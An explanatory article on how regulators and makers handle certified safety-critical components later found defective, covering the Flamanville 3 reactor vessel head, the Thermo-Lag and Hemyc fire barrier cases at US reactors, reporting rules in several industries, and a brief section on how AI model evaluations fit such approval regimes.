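# Recalling or replacing certified safety-critical components later found defective

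## What it means to approve a component and then find it defective

Reactors, aircraft, cars and medical devices contain components whose failure can kill people. Before such a component goes into service, a regulator or the maker formally approves it as fit for the job. The approval may be a licence, a certificate or a clearance. Occasionally someone later discovers that the component is defective or that the test it passed was flawed. The regulator and the maker must then decide how long the component may stay in use, under what precautions, and how to replace every unit with a sound one. If customers already have the product, the usual tool is a recall, an organised campaign to repair, replace or remove it. Safety regulators have decades of experience with this, but trained AI models and the tests used to approve them are newer to safety-critical work.

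On 26 September 2026 the French utility EDF shut down its newest reactor, Flamanville 3 in Normandy, for about 350 days. The purposes include a compulsory first full inspection and, as the news agency AFP reported on Boursorama, replacement of the vessel head, the lid of nearly 100 tonnes that closes the reactor vessel. The nuclear safety regulator had asked for the replacement because of long-known anomalies. The maker disclosed the problem with the steel at the end of 2014, according to the regulator, ASN (ASNR since a merger in 2025). The reactor joined the grid in December 2024. So EDF, with permission, started the reactor with a lid it knew was off specification and ran it for about 21 months.

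A careful regulator might allow that partly because of the kind of fault it was and partly because of the alternatives.

### What an approval covers

An approval can cover a design, a production process or a single item, and European aviation law has a procedure for each. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) No 748/2012* (2012), still in force as amended, a type certificate covers the design: the drawings and specifications, materials, methods of manufacture and operating limits. A production organisation approval covers the factory. A manufacturer without one must show that each item conforms to the design.

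A design fault is present in every unit built, whereas a production fault affects only the units a certain plant made in a certain period, and someone has to work out which those are. The regulation also distinguishes design deficiencies from manufacturing deficiencies, and the holder of the design approval or the manufacturer has to investigate accordingly. At Flamanville, the permission concerned a single vessel, whose lid and bottom were easy to identify.

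An approval basis is the set of tests, analyses and evaluations that an approval rests on. Aviation lawyers use a similar phrase, "type-certification basis", to mean the rules that the aircraft has to meet. These are the airworthiness code in force on the day of application, plus special conditions where the code is inadequate, for instance because a design feature is novel or because similar products have proved unsafe in service. The applicant must show that the aircraft meets the rules, that other factors make up for any rule it does not meet, and that no feature makes it unsafe for its intended uses. A valid certificate can therefore cover known departures from the code if other factors provide an equivalent level of safety.

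The evidence for approval is always a sample. For an aircraft with a new type of turbine engine, the regulation as adopted in 2012 required at least 300 hours of flight testing for reliability and proper functioning, and for most other aircraft at least 150. An airliner in regular service flies 300 hours in five or six weeks. If a fault appears on average once in 100,000 flight hours, the chance of seeing it in 300 hours of testing is about 0.3 per cent. In a fleet of 500 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, it will appear about 15 times a year. Rig tests and calculation reduce the chance of missing such a fault but cannot eliminate it, so some defects will come to light only after approval. The type certificate has no expiry date and stays valid unless the holder stops complying with the rules or surrenders it, or the agency revokes it.

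### Prior approval and self-certification

Reactors, aircraft and high-risk medical devices need approval from an outside body before they go into use. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines the evidence for a device such as an implantable defibrillator before the maker may sell it. In the European Union, independent bodies that governments designate do the equivalent work.

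A nuclear plant needs more than one approval. Framatome, which made the vessel head, gives a timeline in *Flamanville 3 is France’s first generation III+ EPR* that lists a certificate of conformity for the steam supply system and a separate authorisation to load fuel, both in May 2024. A plant can also be approved with parts that must later be replaced. When ASN authorised the commissioning of Flamanville 3, it set deadlines for replacing certain heat exchangers and the bodies of two protection valves.

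Since the 1960s, carmakers in the United States have certified for themselves that each vehicle meets federal safety standards, and no official has to examine the design first. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test cars already on sale and order a recall if a model violates a standard or has a safety defect. A car can meet every standard and still have a safety defect, because the standards don't cover every way a car can fail.

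Prior approval and self-certification differ less than their names suggest. Even for an airliner, the applicant does most of the testing and then declares that it has demonstrated compliance; the agency may review the reports and witness or perform tests. European aviation also has a declaration route, and the amended title of the European Commission's regulation now covers "certification or declaration of compliance". Self-certification removes the regulator's chance to check the product before first use, and it leaves the regulator with less information when a defect appears. A regulator that gave prior approval can reopen its file on the basis for that approval, while a regulator of self-certified products has to start with complaints, accident data and its own tests, and must ask the maker for the rest.

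Prior approval can itself come too late in the manufacturing process to prevent problems cheaply, and rejecting a finished forging may delay a project by years. ASNR reached that conclusion in its 2025 report, which sets out plans to oversee design and manufacture earlier so that deviations do not emerge, or get attention, too late. It has already reviewed the design of the major components for the first reactors of the next French series, which allowed manufacturers to begin production.

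### Three findings that people confuse

A defect is a fault that makes a component less safe than its approvers assumed. For example, a bicycle helmet is defective if it comes out of the mould with a crack in the shell.

A helmet with foam from a supplier who is not on the approved list has a nonconformity, which is a departure from the approved specification or procedure, whether or not it is dangerous. The foam may be as good as the approved foam, or better.

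Finally, the approval basis can be unsound even when no fault has been found in the product. For example, a helmet may have a shell free of defects and the right foam, but a year after it goes on sale, the laboratory discovers that the sensor on its drop-test rig read 20 per cent low. The helmet has not changed, but nobody now has good grounds for thinking that it, or any other model that passed on that rig, protects a head. The helmets may be fine, but they need a new test to establish that.

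The Flamanville lid was nonconforming. ASN's *Anomalie de la cuve du réacteur EPR de Flamanville* (2017) explains that, during forging, the Creusot Forge plant did not remove enough of a zone that naturally contains too much carbon, so the zone ended up in the middle of the finished pieces. Excess carbon could make the steel less able to stop a crack from spreading. The maker ran a test programme to show that the steel was still strong enough in all operating situations, including accidents. In October 2017 the regulator concluded that the steel's mechanical properties were adequate, according to World Nuclear News' *ASN gives go-ahead for Flamanville RPV*.

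The nonconformity was more than a paperwork problem. The original evidence concerned steel of a different composition from the lid's, so it no longer applied. The lid might have been defective, and the maker had to produce new evidence to show that it was not.

To guard against faulty test rigs, aviation rules require the applicant to establish before each certification test that the specimen conforms to the proposed design and that the measuring equipment is adequate and properly calibrated. These checks catch a wrong specimen or a bad instrument, but they do little to catch a test that accurately measures the wrong thing, such as a drop test onto a flat surface when most real falls end on a kerb.

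Each of these findings requires a different search. If one helmet cracks, the maker looks for other cracked ones, perhaps from the same mould. If the foam was changed, the maker finds and tests the batches that used the new foam. If the test rig was faulty, every product it ever passed is suspect, including products from competing makers that have nothing else in common. One finding can also lead to another. If enough helmets crack in use, someone should ask why they passed the approval test.

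### The decisions that follow

Whatever the industry, the people in charge face roughly the same decisions, and in roughly this order:

1. Establish the defect. Investigators work out what is wrong and which units have it. In European aviation the holder of a design approval must report a possible unsafe condition within 72 hours of identifying it, barring exceptional circumstances.
2. Judge its severity. How likely is a failure, how bad would it be, and how many units share the fault?
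3. Stop or continue. The regulator or operator decides whether the component may stay in service at all for the time being.
4. Set interim measures. These are temporary precautions, such as extra inspections, patrols or an operating limit, that lower the risk until the repair.
5. Set a deadline for the permanent correction.
6. Approve a replacement. The new part needs an approval basis of its own, and installing it may need permission too. EDF applied to replace the Flamanville lid in July 2024 and sent its last additional material in March 2026, as the authorisation document from ASNR (2026) records.
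7. Install it everywhere. For a reactor lid that means one building site. For a car part it can mean tracing millions of owners.
8. Verify that every affected unit has the replacement, and that the replacement cures the fault.

Aviation combines several of these steps in one document, the airworthiness directive, which is a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition. Under the 2012 regulation, the agency must issue one when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft that results from a deficiency in the aircraft or a part, and the condition is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft. The directive must state the unsafe condition, the affected aircraft, the required action, the deadline and the date of entry into force. The holder of the type certificate proposes the remedy and the agency approves it. This is sensible because the designer knows the aircraft best, but it leaves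 the first draft of the correction to the company whose design failed.

Real cases return to earlier steps in the list. New measurements change the estimate of severity, which changes the deadline. Deadlines also change for reasons unrelated to the defect. For example, ASN (2023) postponed the deadline for the Flamanville lid after construction delays. A regulator can also grant a named operator or maker an exemption from a requirement, usually with conditions.

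### Why stopping at once is not always safest

In March 2025, EDF detected a leak at the older Flamanville 1 reactor, in a small pipe connected to the primary system, the circuit that holds hot water under high pressure around the core. ASNR's *Flamanville* (2025) reports that EDF then started its existing procedure for bringing the reactor to a safe shutdown.

A weakness that may matter only under rare conditions is harder to judge, because stopping also has risks when people depend on the service. Other plants now have to replace Flamanville 3's 1,600 megawatts for almost a year. Electricity can usually come from elsewhere, but a hospital that stops using all its ventilators of one model may have no replacements.

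Shutting down a plant or removing a component can itself do harm. Removing a suspect defibrillator from a patient requires surgery, and the risk of infection may exceed the risk of leaving the device in. A mild example occurred at the Flamanville 3 reactor within days of the start of its long shutdown. During the shutdown operations, a faulty meter for boron, the element in the cooling water that helps control the chain reaction, triggered the safeguard systems. The news article *350 jours d’arrêt et déjà un incident* (2026) quotes the regulator's notice, which reported no effect on people or the environment. The incident is weak evidence that shutdowns are dangerous, since the protective equipment started as designed, but it shows that things can go wrong during a shutdown and that deciding to stop a reactor does not immediately make it safe.

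Often no spare is available when a component is found defective. In May 2023, the replacement reactor lid for Flamanville was still in production, with delivery planned for the end of summer 2024. Rushing a replacement can introduce a fault that engineers have not found yet, in place of one they understand.

All of these arguments also suit the operator, who loses money every day the plant is idle. A regulator should therefore want figures for the risk of stopping, just as it does for the risk of continuing.

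### AI components and who approves them

An AI component is a stated version of a trained model that performs a function inside a larger system. Examples are the network that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brake, the model that marks suspected tumours on a scan, and a language model that a company's software calls over the internet. The version matters because retraining can change how the model behaves, including in ways nobody intended.

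When the model is part of a regulated product, the rules for that product apply. The FDA reviews a scanner's diagnostic software as a medical device. In an American car, the maker's self-certification covers a braking network just as it covers the seat belts.

Usually no outside body approves a general-purpose model, meaning one that its developer sells for many uses. The developer runs its own evaluations, which test whether the model is capable or safe enough for a use, sometimes invites outside testers, and then decides whether to release it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, but it does not require an authority to approve the model before release. This is closer to the American system for cars than to the one for reactors, but it lacks the detailed federal standards that a car maker must certify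 its cars meet.

The same terms for defects apply to models, but production faults are few because copies of a model are identical. A corrupt file would be a nonconformity, as would a server running a different version from the one the developer evaluated. Almost any other fault is in the design, and so in every copy. An evaluation that did not measure what its designers thought it did is the counterpart of the faulty test rig.

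The larger difference is who has to act. When the maker of the Flamanville lid reported its anomaly, a regulator with the power to refuse the part took over deciding whether it could be used. A developer that discovers a flaw in its own evaluation of a general-purpose model holds the evidence, made the original decision and, in most cases, is the only party that can reverse it.

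## How defects come to light, and what happens when the approval test was wrong

Ordinary use is a poor way to find defects in some safety-critical components. Drivers use their brakes every day, so they soon complain about a fault. But a fire barrier in a reactor building may be in place for forty years without being exposed to a fire, and the plant's daily operation will not reveal that it is defective.

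Most American reactors once relied on a fire barrier material sold as Thermo-Lag. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first accepted it in 1981. About ten years later, the agency concluded that nobody knew how long the material would resist a fire, and the plants took almost ten more years to correct the problem. Both the tests behind the approval and much of what the plants had installed were unsound.

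### Four routes of discovery

The most visible way a defect comes to light is through an event in service, such as the leak at Flamanville 1 in 2025. The evidence is hard to dispute, but by then the component has already failed and may have hurt someone.

In an independent retest, someone other than the maker repeats the approval test or runs a better one. This is the most direct way to show that the original result was wrong, but it costs money and usually destroys the specimen.

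An audit of records is cheaper. The auditor compares the test reports with the standard and with what the factory or plant built, and can review a decade of approvals in a few months. An audit mostly finds gaps in the evidence, which don't establish whether the product is dangerous.

Finally, an employee, a supplier or the maker itself may report the defect, as the maker did with the Flamanville vessel head.

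The defects in Thermo-Lag came to light through a combination of these routes, without a fire. A utility inspected its barriers in 1987 and paid for retests from 1988. In February 1991 the NRC received allegations that the material might not be an adequate barrier, and an audit followed.

### Who must report, and how soon

The law makes some of these disclosures compulsory.

| Rules | Who must report | To whom | Time limit |
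|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear: 10 CFR Part 21 | Plant operators and suppliers of safety-related parts | NRC | 60 days to evaluate a suspected defect; first notice 2 days after a responsible officer learns of the defect, written report within 30 days |
| European aviation: Regulation 748/2012 | Holder of the design approval | The EU's aviation safety agency | 72 hours after identifying a possible unsafe condition |
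| US aviation: 14 CFR 21.3 | Holder of the design approval | Federal Aviation Administration | 24 hours after determining that a reportable failure has occurred |
| US vehicles: 49 CFR Part 573 | Maker of the vehicle or equipment | NHTSA | 5 working days after determining that a safety defect or a breach of a standard exists |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 15 days after learning of a serious incident; 10 if someone died; 2 if it is widespread or disrupts critical infrastructure |

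The nuclear, aviation and vehicle rules already apply. Article 73 depends on the Act's high-risk category, and an amendment of July 2026 postponed the rules for that category to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The short reporting deadlines are less strict than they look, because in aviation and car law they run only from when the company identifies or determines that there is a problem. A company that is still deciding whether there is one has not missed the deadline. The nuclear rules address this by also limiting the time for evaluation, though an operator that needs longer can send an interim report.

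Unlike the other reporting rules, Article 73 applies only after a serious incident, meaning roughly that harm has occurred. A car maker must report a defect even if it has hurt nobody. Article 20 of the Act also requires providers to inform the authorities immediately once they know that a system presents a risk, but it sets no number of days.

All these duties work better for a faulty product than for a faulty test. A laboratory that finds an error in its furnace has not found a defect in any particular barrier, and it may not be the one required to report.

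### What a fire rating means

In March 1975 a major fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama led the NRC to rethink fire protection at every reactor. New rules took effect in February 1981. A reactor has at least two sets of equipment that can shut it down safely, and the rules require one set to stay usable during and after any fire. This is difficult because the cables for both sets often run through the same room.

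Operators could keep the two sets 20 feet (6 metres) apart or enclose one set in a fire barrier. The barrier had to resist fire for three hours, or for one hour if the room also had automatic fire detection and sprinklers or a similar system. The NRC treated the two barrier options as equivalent.

A rating comes from a furnace test. The laboratory builds a specimen, heats the furnace along a standard time-temperature curve, and measures the temperature on the protected side, which may not rise by more than 250 °F (139 °C). If the room starts at 75 °F, the limit is 325 °F (163 °C). This leaves a margin, because the cables the NRC considered begin to degrade at 450 °F (232 °C). The specimen must also withstand a jet of water from a fire hose. The rating is the time until the first failure.

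The standard requires the test specimen to be "truly representative" of the construction being rated. This is easy with a fire door, which leaves the factory complete. But workers assembled Thermo-Lag barriers on site by cutting panels to size, fitting them around a metal tray or pipe full of cables, securing them with steel wire or bands, and filling the joints with paste. Thickness, joints and the spacing of the bands all affect how long the barrier lasts in a fire.

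As the material heats up, it turns from solid to gas, which absorbs heat, and it leaves a layer of char that shields what is behind it. It must stay in place and be thick enough to last the rated time.

### How Thermo-Lag won approval

The maker, Thermal Science, Inc. (TSI) of St. Louis, had sold Thermo-Lag as a spray for structural steel. According to the NRC's 2010 history, *Electric Raceway Fire Barrier Systems in U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, utilities that could not separate their cables needed a quick solution, and TSI had a product with test reports.

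*Final Report of the Special Review Team for the Review of Thermo-Lag* (Miraglia, Plisco and West, 1992) reconstructs the first approval from the files. The Southwest Research Institute, an outside laboratory, ran a one-hour test for the Comanche Peak plant in Texas in September 1981. The NRC received a hand-delivered copy of the test report on 29 October and gave its approval in an internal memorandum 18 days later, on 16 November. The test followed an insurers' standard, under which the specimen passed because the circuits kept working, although one stretch of cable outside the tray had reached 554 °F.

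The reviewers were stricter in 1982 with the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, which had changed the barrier's design and submitted a "simulated" test by TSI to support the change. The NRC rejected the test because the furnace temperature was poorly controlled, the temperature sensors were unsuitable and the quality assurance was doubtful. Southwest then ran a proper test, in which the cable trays got too hot. The NRC accepted the result only for conduits, the metal pipes that carry cables.

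By the summer of 1982 the agency had seen good reasons to be careful with tests that TSI ran itself. In May 1983 it still accepted a three-hour test from TSI's own facility, for a plant in Washington State.

By then TSI was developing ready-made panels and half-pipes, because spraying in a crowded reactor building also coated equipment that needed no protection. Unlike sprayed material, panels have joints, which can open in a fire. Miraglia and colleagues found 49 fire-test reports on Thermo-Lag barriers from 1981 to 1990. When licensing plants, NRC staff had reviewed four of them and accepted three, all of which concerned sprayed specimens. Most plants, however, had installed panels. Most of the 49 reports concerned panels, but NRC staff had apparently never reviewed the panel reports.

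### What the retests measured

The trouble began at River Bend, a Gulf States Utilities plant in Louisiana. In early 1987 the utility checked its fire barriers and 60 per cent failed, with cracks, worn patches and unsealed joints. The subcontractor had also removed the stiffening ribs and the wire mesh that holds the material together in a fire. At this stage the problem looked like a nonconformity at one plant, caused by a careless installer.

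In July 1988, the utility had a three-hour barrier tested as the subcontractor had built it, and it exceeded the temperature limit after 90 minutes. Two more tests at another laboratory in May 1989 were successful, but the utility's staff noticed that TSI had put an extra coating on the specimen that they could not reproduce at the plant.

In October 1989 the utility's own workers built a barrier around a tray 30 inches (76 centimetres) wide, following TSI's published instructions, and Southwest tested it in the furnace. The barrier was supposed to last 180 minutes. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-47* (1991) reports that sensors inside it recorded temperatures above the limit after 45 to 80 minutes. The power cable failed at 60 minutes, the barrier fell apart at 77, and the tray collapsed at 82.

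TSI answered that the test was invalid. The specimen shared a support with a tray covered in another maker's material, and TSI said the seam between the two materials had opened and let hot gas in. Miraglia and colleagues called this possible but unlikely. If gas had come in at the seam, the temperature at the sensor nearer the seam should have jumped at least as soon as at the sensor that overheated first, and it did not. They concluded that the Thermo-Lag around the tray had failed by itself.

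Other laboratories then tried. The retests with a recorded time to the temperature limit compare as follows, in minutes:

| Test | Rating | Time to limit |
|---|---|---|
| River Bend barrier as installed, July 1988 | 180 | 90 |
| River Bend barrier as designed, October 1989 | 180 | 45 to 80, depending on the sensor |
| One-hour panel, NIST, July 1992 | 60 | 22 |
| Three-hour panel, NIST, July 1992 | 180 | 140 |
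| Two barriers built to TSI's instructions, Sandia | 180 | 65 and 55 |
| Copy of one of TSI's own test specimens, Sandia | 180 | 110 |

The NRC's *Information Notice No. 92-55* (1992) reports the figures from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory. They came from small-scale tests of flat panels heated on one side only, which could not settle how a whole barrier would perform. But the tests revealed a new problem: the barrier itself was burning. In the one-hour test, a sensor on the protected side showed 935 °C when the furnace was at 923 °C. Further tests at NIST confirmed that Thermo-Lag is combustible, and the NRC compared the heat it gives off with that of fire-retardant plywood.

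Sandia National Laboratories, another federal laboratory, ran full-size tests, and the NRC had informed the utilities of the results by March 1994. In the most telling test, the last in the table, Sandia rebuilt a specimen from TSI's original tests, and it fell 70 minutes short of three hours. Careless installation at River Bend cannot explain that result. One copy of one specimen does not prove that the original result was false, but a test that supports a safety approval should be repeatable.

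### What the review team found

In June 1991 the NRC set up a special review team. Its report, published in April 1992, mainly concluded that the fire ratings of Thermo-Lag were "indeterminate". The team had shown that the tests could not establish how long any of the barriers would last, though not that every barrier would fail.

Twenty-eight of the 49 tests took place at TSI's own facility, with Industrial Testing Laboratories (ITL), a small St. Louis company, as the official laboratory. ITL's representative told inspectors that his role ended once the raw temperature data came in. He had not compared the specimens' dimensions with the plans or looked at the calibration records. TSI wrote the test reports, and ITL signed them.

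The specimens also differed from what the plants had installed. TSI told the NRC that the material needs 30 days to cure, but one specimen went into the furnace 16 days after its last coat and another nine days after it was built. The trays in the ITL reports were 6 or 12 inches wide, while plants had trays up to 36 inches wide. Only four of the 49 tests used a tray wider than 14 inches. One was the October 1989 failure, and the other three passed with extra bands and mesh that TSI's installation manual did not mention. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-79* (1991), TSI said it had left several essential steps out of the manual because it taught them in its training course.

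TSI's figures for how much to reduce the current in enclosed cables were also in doubt. A fire barrier keeps heat in as well as out, so cables inside one must carry less current or they overheat in normal use. TSI had given plants reductions as low as 7 per cent for a one-hour barrier on a cable tray, but a test for a competitor, 3M, found 37 per cent. Cables at some plants may therefore have been ageing faster than the designers intended.

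Miraglia and colleagues judged their own agency's guidance adequate and put much of the blame on operators who had not checked whether the tests matched their plants. The NRC's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, was more critical of the agency in August 1992. He found that the staff had not reviewed the evidence adequately and had failed seven times between 1982 and 1991 to pursue reports of problems with Thermo-Lag. He thought an inspection of the manufacturer would have revealed the problems with the tests.

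According to the NRC's later account, the staff's position was that its review had been an audit of paperwork and that the utilities were responsible for the accuracy of what they submitted under oath. That description is fair, and it also explains why the system failed. The NRC relied on the utilities, the utilities relied on reports signed by a laboratory, and the laboratory had relied on the manufacturer. Although the approval carried several signatures, only the manufacturer had done any real checking for more than half of the tests.

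The review team rated the safety significance as low because reactor buildings contain little that burns, a real fire heats up more slowly than a test furnace, and most areas have detectors, extinguishing systems and people present. The argument is reasonable, but it is weakest where the NRC had granted an exemption from a requirement, such as the one for sprinklers, because it believed the barrier would hold. The team ranked those places as the most worrying.

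### Ten years of correction

The NRC's first step was a notice to all reactor operators in August 1991, 21 months after the test. It described the River Bend failure but did not require them to act. A second notice, in December, covered faulty installation. On 23 June 1992, the NRC sent out the review team's findings, along with reports of new failures in tests for Comanche Peak.

The next day the agency issued Bulletin 92-01, which required operators to find every Thermo-Lag barrier on small conduits and wide trays, take precautions and report to the NRC in writing. In August, after the NIST tests, a supplement extended the concern to Thermo-Lag barriers generally. Of 111 operating plants, 83 had the material. Most operators declared their barriers inoperable, but those at nine sites at first did not, and some argued that the rooms held too little fuel for a long fire. The NRC rejected this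 argument and counted a barrier as operable only if a relevant test showed that it lasted its one or three hours, which in effect shifted the burden of proof to the operators relying on it.

The usual precaution was a fire watch, in which someone walks through the affected rooms, typically once an hour, looking for smoke, flames and anything likely to start a fire. River Bend had hourly patrols from 1987. Patrols are cheap and a plant can start them the same day. A patrol may catch a fire early, but it does not keep the cables cool as a barrier is meant to, and where there are no working detectors a fire could burn for most of an hour before anyone came by. The one-hour panel at NIST had passed its limit in 22 minutes. Patrols seem acceptable as an interim measure for a few months, but the NRC required the precautions to stay until the operator could show that the barriers worked, and in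 some plants that took years.

In December 1992 the NRC issued Generic Letter 92-08, asking each operator how its barriers had qualified and what it would do about them. The operators of 71 reactors answered that they would wait for a joint test programme by the industry's association. By December 1993 the NRC doubted that a limited number of tests could cover so many different arrangements of trays and pipes, and it told operators that they would need plant-specific solutions. The joint programme was a sensible way to save money, but it also gave most operators a reason to put off permanent repairs.

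In March 1994 the NRC issued more detailed criteria for testing fire barriers. These were needed before anything was replaced, because a new product that had passed the old sort of test might have had the same weakness. One replacement, Darmatt KM-1, met the new criteria in a one-hour test in June 1994. The average temperature in the hottest tray or pipe rose by 65 °C, less than half the limit.

Engineers recalculated which cables a plant needed after a fire and found that some barriers were unnecessary. Operators moved other cables to different rooms or replaced the barrier. Many kept the Thermo-Lag and strengthened it. Tests for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, showed that one layer could protect conduits of 4 inches or more for an hour, that thinner conduits needed a second layer, and that steel mesh kept the joints from opening. The NRC eventually concluded that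 Thermo-Lag is acceptable if proper tests cover the way the plant uses it, so much of the material could stay.

Some operators missed their own completion dates by as much as three years. From 1998, the NRC made the dates legally binding by issuing confirmatory orders that wrote them into the plants' licences. The NRC lists 17 plants with such orders. The first reported completion in October 1998 and the last, Turkey Point in Florida, in June 2001, nine years after the bulletin.

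Other operators relied on workers instead of barriers. If a fire destroyed the cables to a valve, a worker would turn the valve by hand. The rules did not list such manual actions as an alternative to a barrier for cables in the same fire area, but some plants relied on them without the NRC's approval. In 2005 the agency proposed allowing them under set conditions, but it withdrew the proposal in 2006. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), a campaign group that opposes nuclear power, argued against accepting manual actions in place of barriers. The disagreement is about what conditions to assume during a fire. Turning a valve is simple if the worker has plenty of time and a clear route, but the worker may have to find it through smoke while several other things are going wrong. A passive barrier does not depend on a worker reaching the valve.

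### The manufacturer in court

In March 1994 ITL and its president pleaded guilty to five counts of making false statements or helping others to make them. The court fined the company $150,000. A grand jury then indicted TSI and its president, Rubin Feldman, for conspiring with ITL to deceive the NRC. After a two-month trial, a jury acquitted both on all counts on 1 August 1995. The NRC reported the acquittal to operators in *Information Notice No. 94-86, Supplement 1* (1995), but in 1996 it still proposed a civil fine of $900,000 against TSI.

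The acquittal is a reason not to describe the case as a simple fraud. But the NRC pointed out that the trial had not resolved any of the technical questions, and operators had to continue their repairs. A regulator that waited for a verdict on the maker's honesty would have lost three years and still had to answer those questions.

### Hemyc and MT

Hemyc, like Thermo-Lag, was a barrier with a rating from the early 1980s. It is a mat of ceramic fibre in a fabric cover, and plants used it as a one-hour barrier. MT, a thicker version with a heat-absorbing layer, was meant to last three hours. Hemyc had qualified under the same insurers' standard that was used for the first Thermo-Lag test. That standard allowed a barrier to pass even if the cables inside were being damaged.

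In 1994 the NRC included Hemyc in a series of small fire tests, and it exceeded the temperature limit within 25 minutes. According to a later report by the Inspector General, the agency did not tell the operators. Inspectors raised the matter again at three plants in 1999 and 2000. In August 2000 NRC specialists concluded that the tests used to justify Hemyc at one of these plants, Shearon Harris in North Carolina, did not support its rating. The agency asked the industry to run new tests voluntarily, but the industry declined, saying the NRC had accepted the original ones.

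The NRC ran its own full-size tests in 2005. The Hemyc mats did not last the hour. Their fabric cover shrank in the heat and pulled the joints open, a failure nobody had identified before. None of the trays and pipes wrapped in MT met the three-hour criteria. The NRC told operators about Hemyc in April 2005, eleven years after the small test, and in April 2006 asked them whether they relied on either product and what they would do about it.

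The NRC gives two reasons for the long delay with Hemyc, even though the Thermo-Lag affair had already shown that the old tests were unreliable. First, Hemyc was only a one-hour barrier, used in places with other layers of fire protection, so the staff did not see its uncertain rating as a significant risk. Second, from 1993 to 1998 the staff was busy with Thermo-Lag and two other deficient barriers, Kaowool and FP-60.

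Both reasons carry some weight. Thermo-Lag was in three-quarters of the plants, and an agency with few fire specialists had to choose what to examine first. The small tests could not prove that a complete Hemyc barrier would fail. But a shortage of staff hardly explains why the agency kept a bad result from the operators, who could have started patrols or tests of their own. The wider problem was no surprise either, since the NRC's chairman had promised Congress in 1993 to assess every type of fire barrier that protected cables. The Inspector General reported all this in January 2008, and Dale Klein, then the NRC's chairman, agreed with most of it.

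## Operating for a limited time with a defective part: the Flamanville reactor vessel head

In October 2017, before the Flamanville 3 reactor had run, the French regulator ASN decided that the reactor vessel's lid could stay in use until the end of 2024. When construction fell further behind, ASN changed the deadline to the reactor's first major outage. ASN had set a deadline from the outset, whereas American nuclear plants relied on suspect fire barriers for years before the NRC gave any of them a binding date for the repair.

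ASN accepted the maker's evidence that the steel was tough enough. It limited the lid's time in service because nobody had shown how to check that the lid would stay free of cracks.

### The part and the fault

The reactor vessel is the steel container that holds the nuclear fuel. In normal operation it is full of water at 155 bar and about 300 °C, according to *Analyse des conséquences de l’anomalie de fabrication du fond et du couvercle* (2017) by IRSN, the public institute that advised ASN on technical questions until the two merged. The lid, or closure head, is more than 5 metres across and comes off for refuelling. It carries the mechanisms that move the control rods, which regulate the chain reaction. The bottom of the vessel is a similar forged dome, but it does not come off.

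A reactor has emergency systems to cope with a broken pipe. But if the vessel itself breaks, nothing cools the fuel, as ASN's *Flamanville 3 EPR reactor pressure vessel anomaly* (2017) explains. The operator therefore has to demonstrate that the vessel cannot break.

As a large ingot cools, carbon collects near the top, which solidifies last. The forge failed to remove this excess carbon. The design code allows at most 0.22 per cent carbon in the finished part. A core sample from the centre of a similar lid contained 0.30 per cent, according to the technical note *Précisions techniques sur les anomalies de fabrication de la cuve de l’EPR* (2015). The affected zone in that lid was about a metre across and reached more than halfway through the steel.

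Extra carbon makes steel harder to pull apart but lowers its toughness, which is its ability to stop a crack from growing. An impact test gives a quick estimate of toughness by breaking a small notched bar with a pendulum and measuring the energy the bar absorbs. French rules set a minimum of 60 joules at 0 °C. Framatome's *Demande de modification de l'autorisation relative à la mise en service* (2022) records that the six bars from the similar lid absorbed 36, 52, 48, 47, 62 and 64 joules. Four of the six fell below the minimum, and the average was 52 joules.

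This kind of steel changes from ductile to brittle as it cools, and extra carbon raises the temperature at which this happens. The vessel is therefore most at risk during a thermal shock, for example when emergency systems inject cold water into a hot reactor. The sudden cooling puts the steel under stress while making it less tough.

### Installed before it was approved

Areva NP's Creusot Forge plant made the two domes in 2006 and 2007. Rules from 2005 required a process called technical qualification, in which the manufacturer had to show that a large forging has the required properties throughout, including in ordinary zones that nobody used to test. According to ASN's *Background to the discovery of the anomaly affecting the Flamanville EPR reactor*, the regulator reminded Areva of the extra tests in July 2007. Areva sent files with only very partial results in 2008 and 2010, and ASN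 repeated its demand in March 2011. Areva proposed a test programme in 2012 and delivered the first results at the end of 2014.

By then the vessel was in the reactor building, where workers had installed it in January 2014, according to World Nuclear News' *ASN gives final opinion on Flamanville EPR vessel*. A 2007 government decree had authorised the plant's construction, but the vessel had no approval for service, and its technical qualification was incomplete.

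So ASN, unlike the NRC with Thermo-Lag, had no earlier approval to withdraw and could in principle refuse the part. But rejecting the bottom would have meant lifting the vessel out, replacing the dome, putting the vessel back and rebuilding some of the structures around it. ASN and IRSN's *Analysis of the consequences of the anomaly in the Flamanville EPR reactor* (2017) reports that Areva and EDF estimated 86 months for this work and at least 75 months for a new lid. The vessel had been installed during the seven years between ASN's reminder and the first results, which made the bottom very hard to reject.

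### Testing steel that nobody could cut

Most toughness tests destroy the sample, so Areva could not run them on the Flamanville domes. It tested three other domes instead: a lid forged for Hinkley Point in Britain, and a lid and a bottom forged for an American project. ASN accepted the approach, with reservations, in December 2015. After the first results in April 2016, Areva changed and extended the programme, and ASN added demands.

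The argument started from the fact that a sudden fracture needs three things at once: a harmful crack, steel that is not tough enough, and a heavy load. Areva examined each of them.

It inspected the domes for cracks and found none large enough to detect. For the calculations it nevertheless assumed a crack of the smallest detectable size, and it repeated them for a crack 20 millimetres high. It listed the situations that put stress on the domes, mainly rapid temperature changes during start-up, shutdown and accidents. Then it measured the toughness of the carbon-rich steel and combined the three in a reserve factor:

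reserve factor = toughness ÷ (safety factor × stress on the crack)

A result above 1 means the crack would not start to grow, even with the safety factor included. All the results were above 1, but the excess carbon had reduced them significantly.

Framatome, which took over this work from Areva NP in 2018, reports 1,722 mechanical tests. Of 614 toughness measurements in the carbon-rich zones, 601 were at least as good as the design code assumes for normal steel. The code's toughness curve had to shift by at most 20 °C to cover the test results. In 2015, Areva had guessed about 35 °C, and in any case less than 70 °C. The calculations added 25 °C for the step from the test domes to the real ones and 15 °C for ageing. Framatome still claimed a margin of typically 50 °C.

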